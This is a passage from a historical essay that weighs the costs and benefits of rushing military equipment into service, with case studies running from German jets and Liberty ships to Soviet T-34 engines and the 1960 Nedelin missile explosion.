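Budrass is less convincing on safety. He quotes an official who told a meeting on 25 May 1943 that the Jumo 004 was more mature than any piston engine. The meeting approved mass production, but later that year turbine blades began to break. Junkers looked for flaws in the metal until December, when a vibration specialist, Max Bentele, found that the blades had a natural frequency within the engine's normal running range. At the matching engine speed, each push from the gas added to the last, like pushes on a swing, until the blade cracked. Junkers shortened the blades by a millimetre,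 made them taper more and cut the engine's top speed from 9,000 to 8,700 revolutions a minute. Full production began early in 1944. The ministry had approved an engine with a hidden defect, but testing revealed it before the engine reached a squadron.

Replacing engines on schedule protects a pilot against wear, but not against a blade that breaks early or a turbine he has just overheated. Neither Giffard's reply nor Budrass's review gives the number of failures in flight per thousand hours, which we would need to judge how dangerous the Jumo 004 was. The dates also weaken Giffard's argument about labour. Engineers began the cheap version about three years before the SS brought the first prisoners to the mountain, so the ease of building it there explains the scale of production better than it explains the original design.

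The short life of the Me 262's engine does not count as a result of rushed deployment, because the Luftwaffe knew about it and another year of tests would not have fixed the nickel shortage. Hitler did not cause the engine's late arrival either, although many popular accounts blame him for it. His order to use the Me 262 as a bomber delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks.

### The Me 163 and the He 162

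The time between an aircraft's first flight and its entry into service gives a rough measure of hurry.

| Aircraft | First flight under jet or rocket power | Entered service | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messerschmitt Me 163 (Germany) | 1941 | 1944 | Nearly 3 years |
| Messerschmitt Me 262 (Germany) | July 1942 | April 1944 | 21 months |
| Gloster Meteor (Britain) | March 1943 | July 1944 | 16 months |
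| Lockheed P-80 (United States) | January 1944 | Early 1945 | About a year |
| Heinkel He 162 (Germany) | December 1944 | January 1945 | About a month |

The Me 163 was the least rushed of the five by this measure, yet it may have been the most dangerous. This small rocket-powered interceptor burned two liquids, concentrated hydrogen peroxide and a mixture of hydrazine and methanol, that ignited on contact with each other. The engine therefore needed no spark, but any leak could start a fire or an explosion. Separate trucks delivered the liquids, and one left before the other arrived. The peroxide also attacked human skin, and in 1943 it contributed to the death of the fighter ace Josef Pöhs after a failed take-off broke a fuel line.

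The Me 163's fuel ran out after four to seven and a half minutes, which limited it to targets within about 40 km. The pilot then had to glide home and had only one chance to land. The aircraft dropped its wheels after take-off and landed on a skid. A rising air current could carry it past the landing site, and a hard landing could injure the pilot's back or burst a fuel line. Factories built about 370 Me 163s, whose pilots shot down 9 to 18 Allied aircraft for ten losses in combat. Many other pilots died during take-off, testing or training.

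Most of these dangers appeared in the trials. Engineers improved the landing flaps, but they could not remove the volatile fuel or the unpowered landing without giving up the aircraft's main advantages, speed and rate of climb. The Luftwaffe would have learned little new from more testing.

On 10 September 1944 the Air Ministry issued the specification that led to the He 162, a cheap single-engined jet built largely of wood, and demanded mass production by 1 January. Planners hoped that barely trained pilots, including teenagers who had flown only gliders, could fly it. Heinkel flew the first one on 6 December, 87 days after the specification. The glue on an undercarriage door failed during the flight, and the pilot had to land.

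Four days after the Heinkel He 162 first flew, the test pilot Gotthold Peter demonstrated it to officials. Part of the wing came away, and he died in the crash. Bombing had destroyed the factory that made the usual adhesive, and the substitute was weaker and damaged the wood. Heinkel began to strengthen the wing but kept flying and building the existing design. In about three weeks of operations in the spring of 1945, the first unit to use the He 162 lost 13 aircraft and ten pilots. The Allies shot down only two of the 13. Engine flame-outs and structural failures caused most of the other losses, and at least two pilots died after running out of fuel.

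This was rushed deployment in the strict sense. Leaving glued samples in damp air for a few weeks and then pulling them apart was an ordinary test for wooden aircraft, and it would probably have revealed the weakness. The failed door was already a warning. Germany would have lost almost nothing by waiting, since it surrendered in May and the He 162 shot down hardly any aircraft.

### The P-80 and the Meteor

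Fast design alone does not explain such accidents. Lockheed designed and built the first P-80 in 143 days, using a British engine, and it flew well. The production version had a different engine, and several accidents followed. On 20 October 1944 Lockheed's chief test pilot, Milo Burcham, died at Burbank in California when the main fuel pump failed just after take-off. The aircraft had a new emergency pump, but nobody had told him about it. In January 1945 an engine fire killed Major Frederic Borsodi in England, where he was showing the fighter to Allied airmen. In March a turbine broke up and cut the tail off another P-80, and the test pilot Tony LeVier parachuted out but badly injured his back.

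On 6 August 1945 the main pump failed again during take-off from Burbank. The pilot was Major Richard Bong, who had shot down 40 Japanese aircraft, more than any other American, but had flown the P-80 for only a little over four hours. He jumped too low for his parachute to open. Investigators concluded that he had apparently forgotten to switch on the emergency pump.

Nine and a half months after Burcham's death, protection against the fault still depended on the pilot remembering to switch on a backup pump in the busiest seconds of a flight. A backup that started automatically might have saved both men. No P-80 fought in the Second World War, so delaying the aircraft until the main pump was reliable would have done little harm.

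Britain's jets had longer-lasting engines, but its first jet fighter, the Meteor, was still dangerous to fly. The RAF lost 890 Meteors, including 145 in 1953, or one every two and a half days that year. About 450 pilots died. Poor brakes and faulty landing gear contributed. The Meteor could also stay in the air for less than an hour, so a pilot who got lost in cloud soon ran out of fuel.

The Meteor's two engines were also far apart on the wings. If one stopped, the other pushed the aircraft sideways, and the pilot had to hold it straight with the rudder. Below a certain speed, the air moved too slowly over the rudder for it to counter the push, and the Meteor rolled over. The RAF made pilots practise flying on one engine, and the exercise killed many of them. Early Meteors had no ejection seats. Climbing out of a cockpit at jet speed was hard, and a pilot who managed it might hit the tail.

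### The US Navy's long transition

The US Navy introduced its first operational jet in 1947. In *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (2010), Robert Rubel, a former naval pilot, argues that the transition lasted until 1988, when the Navy's accident rate matched the Air Force's. In the worst year, 1954, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew. They had well over 50 accidents per 100,000 flying hours, close to the rate for Army aircraft in the United States in 1944. The rate for fighters and attack aircraft on carriers was much higher.

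Between 1949 and 1988, naval aviation lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 crew. These totals include helicopters, trainers and patrol planes, so they don't measure jet accidents alone. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusader jets built, 1,106 were in mishaps, which can leave an aircraft fit for repair. Rubel overstates the losses by writing as if all 1,106 had been destroyed.

The Navy ordered aircraft into series production before flight testing had finished because it feared that fast Soviet bombers would leave its carriers defenceless. It gave contracts to several companies, hoping that at least one design would work. Between 1945 and 1959, 22 Navy fighters made their first flights, but only five did so in the next 46 years. Some of the 22 served for many years, while others, such as the F7U Cutlass, were disappointments and served only briefly.

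Part of the pressure came from Washington. Air Force leaders argued that long-range bombers with atomic weapons had made naval aviation irrelevant, and in 1949 the Secretary of Defense cancelled a large new carrier. The admirals protested to Congress and won approval for another carrier in 1951, but they still needed a jet that could deliver a nuclear bomb. They wanted it to fly at night and in bad weather, which made carrier landings more dangerous. One former pilot recalled that people in the squadron that supplied night fighters to East Coast carriers more or less wrote off the aircraft as soon as a detachment left.

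Old planning habits were dangerous too. In 1950, during the Korean War, a carrier staff tried to move 64 Panther jets from one ship to another. The weather had closed the airfields ashore and the decks were pitching, but the jets burned fuel much faster than propeller aircraft and could not wait for calmer seas. Gerald Miller, a staff member who later became a vice admiral, remembered that "we broke up those planes in some numbers", and that the admiral put his head in his hands and shook.

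### What brought the accident rate down

Ejection seats reduced deaths but did not prevent crashes. Two-seat trainers, which arrived in the late 1940s, made crashes less common. Before then, a pilot's first flight in a P-80 or a Meteor was usually also his first solo in a jet. Simulators later let crews practise engine failures on the ground, which avoided the kind of training accident that had killed so many Meteor pilots.

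Pilots needed specific training for swept wings, which reduce drag near the speed of sound but at low speed tend to lose lift first at the tips. The tips are towards the back of the aircraft, so the nose then rises, which slows the aircraft further. A pilot used to straight wings could easily make this worse while landing.

The Navy's biggest changes were organisational. In 1953 Captain James Flatley wrote a highly critical report on its flying safety, which Rubel credits with changing the whole culture. The Navy set up squadrons that trained new pilots on the aircraft they would fly in the fleet, which General Spaatz had asked the Army to do in 1943. It also trained safety officers, improved its accident investigations and published accounts of near misses. Many pilots resisted. In 1961 a Navy magazine was still trying to reassure those who feared that standard procedures would stop them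 thinking for themselves in an emergency.

Bohn (2013), a study of the checklist, finds that checklists, fixed routines and tables of engine settings reduced accidents during the Second World War, but that only a few air forces had fully adopted them by 1945. The magazine article *General Curtis LeMay* credits them with much of the improvement at Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. LeMay, its commander, required detailed checks before every flight and went over each accident with the officer in charge. The accident rate fell to about 9 per 100,000 flying hours by the end of 1956. The writer, a former B-52 navigator, clearly admires LeMay, and bomber crews never had to land on ships, so the figure does not show how much checklists alone would have helped the Navy.

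### Haste and the price of learning

Some of the deaths would have happened without any rush. Rubel writes that in 1946 nobody knew a fast jet needed a tailplane that moved as one piece, powered controls with artificial feel, or automatic damping of its swings from side to side. Designers learned this from aircraft that lacked these features. The Navy did not skip a standard test that would have revealed these needs, because none existed, but flying a few prototypes for longer would have put fewer pilots at risk.

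Experienced pilots struggled even with an unhurried change of aircraft. Rubel watched the Navy replace a propeller-driven submarine hunter, the S-2, with a jet, the S-3, decades after it first sent jets to sea. The senior pilots had the most trouble, and some left, crashed or failed their flight checks. Rubel notes that naval flying had almost as high an accident rate before the Second World War as in the early jet years. If so, flying from ships was already dangerous before jets, and haste explains only part of the toll of 1954.

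The clearest avoidable harm came from the Navy's slowness to change its training. The Air Force faced the same new technology and gave its flight safety directorate 525 people, while the Navy's first safety agency had 25. The Navy bought jets as fast as it could, but Flatley's report came four years after they began to reach the fleet in large numbers. The Navy could have made most of the changes that followed with the aircraft and knowledge of 1949.

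## Whether accepting unreliable equipment was rational

The US Navy ordered jets before it had finished testing them because it feared Soviet bombers more than crashes. Whether such a choice is rational depends on how the harm from defects compares with the harm from delay. A few wartime cases have enough figures to estimate both.

### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a service has new equipment that it has not fully tested. It can put the equipment into use now and find the remaining faults there, or it can wait, test and make repairs first. Fielding it now is the better choice if

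bT + c > pqL

- T is the length of the delay in months.
- b is what the equipment would achieve each month, beyond what the service would achieve with whatever it used instead.
- c is the cost of the tests.
- p is the probability that the equipment has a serious defect.
- q is the probability that the tests would reveal the defect.
- L is the extra harm the defect does if users discover it instead of testers, including the cost of repairing equipment already in service.

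Waiting for tests makes sense only if it would prevent more harm on average than it would cause. Suppose a new aircraft would save ten lives a month, six months of tests would have no other downside, there is a 50% chance of a serious defect, and the tests would find it 80% of the time. Waiting would lose 60 lives and prevent, on average, 40% of the deaths the defect would cause, so the tests are worth waiting for only if the defect would kill more than 150 people.

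It is easy to overestimate b by counting everything the equipment does. Submarines without the Mark 14 torpedo would have fired the older Mark 10, so b for the Mark 14 is only its added benefit over the Mark 10. It is also easy to overestimate q. The standard tests of ship steel could not detect brittleness in the cold, so q for those tests was close to zero, and six more months of them would have delayed the ships without revealing the problem.

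The inequality treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, although a rival may respond by cutting its own tests. It also assumes that testing delays deployment. A service can often test some units while it uses the rest, in which case T is zero.

### How failures fall with use

Fielding early works better if the equipment then improves quickly. Engineers often describe reliability growth with the formula

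N(t) = λt^β

Here t is the combined running time of all the units, N(t) is the expected number of failures by then, and λ is the number expected in the first hour. Failures come at a constant rate if β is 1 and become rarer if β is below 1. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of N(t), λβt^(β−1).

With λ = 1 and β = 0.6, the failure rate after 100 hours is 0.6 × 100^(−0.4), or 0.095 failures an hour. After 1,000 hours it is 0.038, so the average gap between failures grows from about 10.5 hours to about 26. Roughly 16 failures happen in the first 100 hours and 63 in the first 1,000, so about a quarter of the failures happen in the first tenth of the running time.

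Somebody has to face those first 16 failures, on a test range or in battle. They do the least harm when nobody's safety depends on the equipment, as when engineers watch an engine on a test stand. If somebody must be on board, it should be a volunteer who knows the equipment is unproven and whose reports go straight to the designers. The designers must then protect later users. Lockheed's test pilot died when the P-80's fuel pump failed, and the same fault killed Major Bong nine and a half months later.

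Failures become rarer only if somebody acts on them. By August 1942 American submarines had fired more than 800 Mark 14s, but β was in effect 1. The torpedo was hardly any better than in December because the Bureau of Ordnance had spent most of that time denying the reports of failures.

Later welded ships were less likely to fracture. Thompson estimates that a ship built at Calship with 350,000 hours of direct labour had about one chance in three of fracturing within two and a half years if the yard laid its keel before May 1943. After that month's design changes, the chance was about one in ten for a ship built just as fast. The improvement came from people who studied the early cracks and changed the later ships. Individual ships did not become safer with age, since their monthly risk of fracture stayed roughly constant.

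Thompson's figures also weaken the case for testing a few welded ships through a winter before building the rest. He estimates that a ship that took 1.25 million hours of direct labour, like Calship's earliest, had almost no chance of fracturing, and that the risk grew as the yard sped up. A trial of the first, slowly built ships could have gone well and given false confidence in the later ones. The estimate comes from one yard, and ships elsewhere did crack early, but it shows how a test can miss a defect caused by the pace of production.

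### What a delay to the Liberty ships would have cost

When the United States entered the war, it planned to build 12 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping in 1942 and 1943. Deadweight is the weight a ship can carry, including its fuel. President Roosevelt raised the target to 18 million in January 1942, and further increases brought it to almost 27 million by the summer, according to the Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). The yards delivered slightly more than that.

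The people in charge knew they were giving up some durability. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping wrote to its inspectors and the shipyards that early completion was "of greater national importance than the high measure of perfection required for full durability". Thompson notes that the Maritime Commission's production officials discussed the letter and raised no objection.

The British official naval history, in ibiblio's *Appendix O*, lists 1,160 British, Allied and neutral merchant ships that submarines sank in 1942, an average of 97 a month. The average monthly loss was equal in total size to about 73 Liberty ships. Fractures destroyed eight welded merchant ships in the whole war, or 0.17% of those built, which is as many ships as submarines sank every two and a half days in 1942.

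A six-month delay would have withheld at least half of the 8.1 million deadweight tons that American yards delivered in 1942, since output was rising through the year. The missing 4 million tons would have equalled about a third of the American merchant fleet of July 1942. The Truman Committee calculated that one Liberty ship could carry 440 tanks or 2,840 jeeps. By the start of 1944, 1,419 Liberties had delivered about 30 million tons of cargo, or roughly two full loads each, and many had only recently entered service.

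Counting only sinkings understates the harm from fractures, because most of the cracked ships stayed afloat but needed repairs. Thompson estimates that each of the most serious fractures took two months of service and 150,000 hours of labour, and each fracture in the next class took one month and 50,000 hours. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered at least one fracture of the most serious class, and another 291 had suffered at least one of the next class.

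The table converts all of this into ship-months, meaning one ship in service for one month. It assumes that a ship took 475,000 hours to build, as Calship's last Liberty did, and then served for 30 months, about the average for Calship's ships.

| Cost | Ship-months |
|---|---|
| Cracked Liberties out of service for repairs | 500 |
| New ships that the repair workers could have built instead (63) | 1,900 |
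| Ships lost (all eight, counted as Liberties) | 240 |
| Total cost of the fractures | about 2,600 |
| Cost of delaying all 2,700 Liberties by one month | 2,700 |

The fractures therefore lost about as much shipping as a one-month delay would have. Some ships cracked several times, which might double the figure, but even two months would have been too short to include a winter at sea. The comparison also favours waiting, because it assumes that the delay would have prevented every crack. Thompson's own estimate for Calship supports the same conclusion. The expected loss from fractures never exceeded 3% of the labour that the yard's first ships required, while the labour needed for each ship fell by almost three quarters.

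The Commission limited its risk by choosing an old engine design. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Workhorse of the Fleet* traces it to a steam engine of about 1910, already close to obsolete. The planners chose it because firms that had never made marine engines could produce its standard parts, and crews could learn to run it quickly. Some of the men who oiled and fired these engines were only 16 and had three months' training. An engine type that had been at sea for decades was unlikely to have many undiscovered faults, so p was low for the engine, but the welded hull was untried.

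The case for speed also weakened with time. Submarines sank an average of 63 ships a month in the first five months of 1943, while American yards delivered an average of 158 a month over that year. The Commission could have paused work after the Schenectady split in January 1943, though a pause would have been reckless a year earlier. It did not need to, because the yards could apply the remedies without stopping work.

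### Soviet tank engines

The best-known argument for deliberately making equipment unreliable comes from the Soviet T-34 tank. According to Weapons and Warfare, Soviet planners found that a tank lasted less than six months at the front and about 14 hours in combat, so they saw no sense in an engine or gearbox that could run for more than 1,500 km. Factories used looser tolerances and cheaper metal, simplified 770 parts and eliminated more than 5,600. Between 1941 and 1943 the price of a T-34 fell from 269,000 roubles to 135,000. At half the price, the simpler tank is the better buy if it achieves more than half as much as the original.

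Even if we accept the argument's premises, a tank's average life is a poor guide to how long its engine should last. Suppose tanks run for an average of 100 engine hours before the enemy destroys them, and the danger is the same in every hour. The share of tanks that survive for h hours is then e^(−h/100). If engines last exactly 100 hours, 37% of the tanks outlive their engines and need new ones, compared with only 8% if engines last 250 hours.

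In 1941 the Red Army had hardly any spare tank engines. General Georgy Zhukov, chief of the General Staff, and the head of the tank directorate complained to Stalin in a letter, translated in Tank Archives' *Engine Crisis* (2016), that tank engines lasted only 100 hours and that some tanks were unfit for combat as a result. In a year and a half the factories had shipped 85 spare diesel engines, one for every 22 tanks, and the army expected to need 450 to 500 replacements in July alone. German units, by contrast, could tolerate Junkers' short-lived jet engine partly because they had plenty of spares.

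Other documents on the same site suggest that Soviet officials wanted a durable engine all along. In 1940 the makers guaranteed the T-34's V-2 engine for 150 hours, and once it met that standard the army demanded 250, according to Tank Archives' *The Myth of the Disposable T-34* (2019). The German invasion then forced the factories to move east and lose skilled workers, and the guarantee fell to 100 hours. On 21 April 1942 the minister for tank production offered prizes to anyone who could extend it, with a top prize of 10,000 roubles for a guarantee of 350 hours, according to Tank Archives' *V-2 Improvements* (2019). By 1945 the guarantee was 250 hours, and one Soviet tank army found that its T-34s and its American Shermans both lasted 250 to 300 hours, according to Tank Archives (2013).

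The figure of 14 hours in combat is misleading too, because crews and mechanics could often repair knocked-out tanks. Tank Archives' *reliability and repairs in 2nd tank army* (2017) covers one army's offensive during the Battle of Kursk. From 16 to 31 July 1943 the enemy knocked out 235 of its T-34s, but only 61 were beyond repair. Another 71 broke down in battle. At the start, 167 of the army's 238 working T-34s had only 50 to 100 hours of engine life left, so longer-lasting engines would have been useful to it within weeks.

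Crews did not always receive the equipment officials wanted. A forum discussion, *WWII tank engine longevity?*, quotes the writer Kavalerchik on a report by the Soviet tank research institute, which found that T-34s travelled no more than 200 km on average before they needed a major overhaul, although the guarantee was 1,000 km. A T-34 that the Americans tested at Aberdeen, Maryland, broke down beyond repair after 343 km because dirt had got into the cylinders. Tank Archives disputes the idea that the tanks were disposable, but the drivers it names who got more than 300 hours from an engine were probably exceptional.

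The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union accepted unreliable tanks and tried to improve them, with little sign that it planned the unreliability. Accepting it was still reasonable. Weapons and Warfare estimates that the country lost 40% of its economic output within six months of the invasion, and in 1942 and 1943 it built nearly three times as many tanks as Germany. A worn engine is also an easier risk to manage than a hidden crack. The army at Kursk knew roughly how many hours each tank had left and could plan repairs, whereas no captain could tell which Liberty ship would split. The case for planned unreliability is strongest for parts that wear out on a known schedule.

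### When hurry paid

Rushing equipment into service was worth the resulting failures for the welded ships of 1942, the T-34 in the first year of the German invasion, and the proximity fuze. The need was urgent in each case, and a typical failure meant losing one shell or one engine, or sending a ship for repairs. The people in charge also kept correcting the faults while production continued. This judgment is least certain for the T-34, because nobody has counted the crews who died when their tanks broke down in battle.

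Rushing the He 162 into service was not worth the defects. It shot down hardly anything, so b was close to zero and even a small defect would have justified waiting. The V-2 is a less obvious example, because another half-year of tests would have eliminated nearly the whole campaign. But the campaign achieved little of military value, so Germany would have lost little by waiting, and building the missile so fast helped to kill thousands of prisoners.

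Live torpedo firings were a different case because the Navy could have done them without holding back any torpedoes, so T was zero and the only cost was c. Ten live shots at $10,000 each would have cost $100,000. Even with only a 5% chance of revealing a serious defect, they would have been worth firing if that defect would otherwise waste more than 200 torpedoes. The submarines fired four times that many in less than eight months of war.

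The shipbuilding programme could also have improved its checks cheaply. The Truman Committee noted that government inspectors in the yards were badly paid, which made it hard to attract experienced people. Better pay would have cost little and would not have delayed any ships. A programme can therefore be right to hurry overall but wrong to skip particular checks.

### Objections

The people who chose speed rarely sailed in the ships, and some shipyard workers gained from it while the crews bore the danger. Workers in Baltimore earned bonuses for fast welding, and nine of them were accused of filling joints with unmelted electrodes and bits of iron and covering them with a thin weld. A court sent one of them, a minor, to a reformatory for 18 months. At Calship, some unskilled welders had friends or relatives take their qualifying tests.

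This objection has force, but delay also harms people who had no say in the shipbuilding schedule, such as soldiers waiting for ammunition. The crews were owed honesty about the risk, and money or protection in return for taking it. The Navy treated its submariners worse in this respect than the Commission treated merchant crews, because it denied that the danger existed and punished a captain who tried to reduce it.

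The planners did not know the defect rate. In its letter, the American Bureau of Shipping accepted ships that would wear out sooner, but it did not mention ships that might snap in half in port. The decision could still be sound if it would have been the same at any plausible defect rate. If a Liberty served for 30 months, a six-month delay would have shortened its service by a fifth. Leaving repairs aside, fractures would have had to destroy about a fifth of the fleet before such a delay saved any shipping, and nobody in 1942 had reason to expect that. Not knowing the defect rate is a much weaker excuse when it is easy to find out, as it was for the torpedo.

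Counting ships leaves out the crew members who may die when a ship breaks in two, but who would not die if it arrived six months late. The case for waiting would be much better if only seamen's lives counted, so the case for speed depends on including the people at the other end of the voyage.

The winning side also wrote most of the assessments. The American Bureau of Shipping urged the yards to hurry and then had a seat on the board that investigated the cracks. Admiral Land, who ran the Maritime Commission, told the Truman Committee that more riveted ships than Liberties had failed completely, but his records were incomplete. The best protection against this bias is to judge decisions by the figures the planners had at the time. The monthly sinkings of early 1942 would have been just as alarming if the Allies had gone on to lose. The He 162's record was also poor, regardless of which side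 built it.

Some harm is permanent. The crack arrestors of February 1944 came too late for the 11 people who had died on the John P. Gaines the year before. Deaths from a shortage of supplies are just as permanent, so permanence alone does not favour waiting. It matters more when a single failure can kill many people, because many may then die before a service learns from its mistake. A Liberty on a cargo voyage carried up to 81 crew and gunners. By the middle of 1944, 235 Liberties also had fittings to carry 300 to 500 prisoners of war each, so a fracture in one of them could put nearly 600 people at risk. The Truman Committee found no deaths that it could attribute to converting cargo ships to carry troops, but it still recommended that Liberties not carry troops or hospital patients except in a very great emergency, and then only with extra strengthening and a convoy.

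## The Nedelin catastrophe, 1960

In October 1960, Soviet officers and engineers rushed the first test of a new missile, and it exploded on the launch pad with about 200 people around it. At least 78 died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's nuclear missile forces. No other rocket accident has killed as many people. American shipyards had hurried in World War II because submarines were sinking dozens of ships a month, but the Soviet Union was at peace, and the pressure to rush came from rivalry alone.

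### A missile to match the boasts

Shortly before the test, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, a NASA history of the Soviet space programme, points out that this was untrue of intercontinental missiles. The only one in service was the R-7, designed by Sergei Korolev. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews could not keep the missile fuelled. Fuelling took eight to ten hours at best, and an American missile could arrive in about half an hour. The defence ministry had once proposed about 50 launch pads for the R-7, but its missile forces got three.

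In 1958 Khrushchev asked Korolev whether an intercontinental missile could use liquid propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures. Korolev, who called them "the devil's venom", said it was impossible. A rival designer, Mikhail Yangel, was willing to try, and in August the government approved his missile, the R-16. The following May it also approved Korolev's competing missile, the R-9, which still used liquid oxygen.

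The government had originally asked for a first launch of the R-16 by June 1961, though the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, whose memoir *Rockets and People* is a main source for the accident, remembered the target as July. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which draws on Chertok, work was ahead of schedule when Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Anatoly Zak's account, RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, also assigns some of the responsibility to Yangel, who was just as eager to please Khrushchev. In September, Yangel sent the missile to the test range at Tyuratam, now called Baikonur, with many technical problems unsolved. Like the developers of the V-2, Nedelin and Yangel created much of the pressure themselves.

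### 23 October: the wrong membranes burst

The R-16 was a two-stage missile about 30 metres tall. It burned a hydrazine compound with a mixture based on nitric acid. Like the liquids in the Me 163 rocket fighter, the two ignited on contact. They were also poisonous and corroded seals. Membranes therefore kept them out of the engines until shortly before launch, when small explosive charges burst the membranes. The missile then had to fly within about two days, according to Zak, or one, according to O. S. Boltenko, a Baikonur veteran who wrote an account for the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

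Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October for a launch at 7 p.m. It leaked more than two drops a second, which the managers accepted as long as somebody contained it. At 6 p.m. controllers sent the command to burst a set of membranes in the second stage. No instrument could show whether a membrane had burst, so technicians climbed into the dark tail of the missile to listen. The command burst membranes in the first stage instead, so the technicians heard a noise close by rather than above them. Moments later, explosive cartridges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves. Engineers found melted insulation and a short circuit, and traced the false command to faults in the design and manufacture of a control panel.

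The officials could now drain the missile or repair it with its tanks full. A drained missile would have had to go back to the factory for new seals, and Boltenko writes that preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month. By then the anniversary would have passed. Zak adds that there was no procedure for draining the R-16.

General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, later said that his team still proposed draining the missile and was refused. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a hobby rocketry forum post by Lorenzo von Matterhorn that quotes Chertok at length, names only one man who recommended draining it to the commission in charge of the test, a Lieutenant Colonel Titov. Nedelin, who chaired the commission, reportedly shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. But this was the R-16's first test, which was supposed to reveal faults so that engineers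 could fix them, and his argument might have better suited a missile on combat duty. The commission moved the launch to 7 p.m. the next day and ordered repairs on the pad.

### 24 October: the switch returns to zero

A device called the programming current distributor started the missile's systems in order during flight, with each of its positions sending the next command. After a series of checks, technicians had left it in its post-launch position, and someone had to return it to zero. On the way back it would pass the position that started the second-stage engine, which was harmless as long as the missile had no electrical power.

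That afternoon the commission scheduled the reset for 30 minutes before launch. According to Boltenko, the commission overlooked that crews would have connected the missile's batteries by then. About an hour before the accident, engineers burst the second-stage membranes, this time by hand with a separate power supply, because they no longer trusted the control panel.

A countdown removes safeguards one at a time, which is safe only in the right order. By 6:45 p.m. hardly any were left.

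| Safeguard | State at 6:45 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Membranes between the second-stage tanks and engine | Burst, leaving one valve in the way |
| No electrical power on board | Batteries connected in both stages |
| Distributor set to zero | Still in its post-launch position |
| Circuits to block a stray engine command | Missing from the design, according to Siddiqi, or already released, according to Boltenko |
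| Unneeded people away from the pad | Most still there |

A witness in the command bunker heard somebody ask whether to move the distributor to zero, and somebody else say "Go ahead." Moving it opened the last valve, and the second-stage engine lit. Its flame burned through the top of the first stage below and set off more than 120 tonnes of propellant. The fireball reached up to 120 metres across, and the fire lasted two hours.

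NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* attributes the explosion to a bad wiring connection. A short circuit damaged the missile the evening before, but the official investigation traced the explosion to the reset.

### The people at the pad

Everyone not needed for the work should have left before fuelling began. About 150 people stayed on 23 October. Siddiqi estimates that about 200 people were near the missile when it exploded, and Zak puts the number at 250. According to the forum post, only about 100 of them had work to do there.

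Witnesses remembered at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the missile would fly. Officials had a wooden viewing terrace 800 metres away, but when the organisers announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad to find out why, and his subordinates followed. He sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. When people suggested that he move, he reportedly answered, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" According to the forum post, he called General Sokolov, the head of a military research institute, a coward for suggesting it. Sokolov left for Moscow and survived.

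The explosion caught technicians on the service platforms, some of them still in safety harnesses. Others ran, but the tar melted under their feet and a fence surrounded the pad. Poisonous fumes killed people who had jumped into pits to escape the flames. One of the dead, Yevgeny Ostashev, managed tests of Korolev's missiles and had come only to get Nedelin's signature on unrelated paperwork.

Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette. Two of the men who joined him, one of them a non-smoker, apparently hoped to persuade him to postpone the launch again.

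### Between 78 and 126 dead

On 28 October the range's acting commander signed a list of 74 dead and 49 injured. Zak reaches a total of 92 by adding 16 of the injured, who died later, and two soldiers whose bodies searchers found outside the site. Wikipedia's *Nedelin catastrophe* attributes a lower total of 78 to a 1994 state commission, and adds only four deaths in hospital to the same 74. The two totals differ mainly over how many of the injured died.

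Chertok put the death toll at 126. Siddiqi repeats that number but warns that reports range from 92 to 165. The Russian Ministry of Emergency Situations' *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024) ("The day when rockets don't launch at Baikonur") gives 78 as the official figure and 126 as Chertok's. None of these accounts explains how Chertok reached his number. He may have added the dead and the injured, since the 74 dead, 49 injured and two soldiers found later make 125. The figure of 92 has the best support because it comes from a signed list, with each addition explained. The forum post's claim that all but a handful of the 250 people died cannot be right, since 49 survivors reached the hospital.

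### Nobody punished, nothing published

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, to lead an investigation, and reportedly told the investigators not to rush to judgment. They had good evidence because a general in the bunker had shouted at his men to leave the control panel switches as they were. The commission found that the direct cause was a design fault in the control system, which allowed the engine valve to open during preparations on the ground. It said that resetting the distributor before switching on the power would have prevented the fire. It also found that the test's managers had been too confident and had made decisions without proper analysis.

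Brezhnev told the staff at Tyuratam that the commission would punish no one, because "All guilty had been punished already." Nedelin and Boris Konoplev, whose bureau had designed the control system, were dead, but Yangel and whoever had been telephoning from the Kremlin were still alive. To its credit, the commission did not blame a junior technician for turning the switch.

On 26 October Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash. Officials advised the other families to say the same about their own relatives. At the hospital, officials at first refused to tell doctors which chemical had poisoned the patients, and gave way only after several demands. Secrecy probably kept more from Soviet citizens than from American intelligence. The truth did not appear in the Soviet press until 1989, in the magazine Ogonyok, but an American reconnaissance satellite had photographed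 the damaged launch pad in November 1960, according to The Space Review.

### Flying again

The commission called for more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and test launches to resume in November, so the schedule was still rushed. The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961. Boltenko calls the launch successful, while the forum post says it failed. No one was hurt, and the missile entered service that October.

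The accident also helped to delay the first human spaceflight, which the government had approved for December 1960. The programme's leaders asked to fly two uncrewed spacecraft first. The first went off course while returning to Earth, and its self-destruct system killed the two dogs on board. The second never reached orbit because a rocket engine stopped early. The Soviet Union still put the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961.

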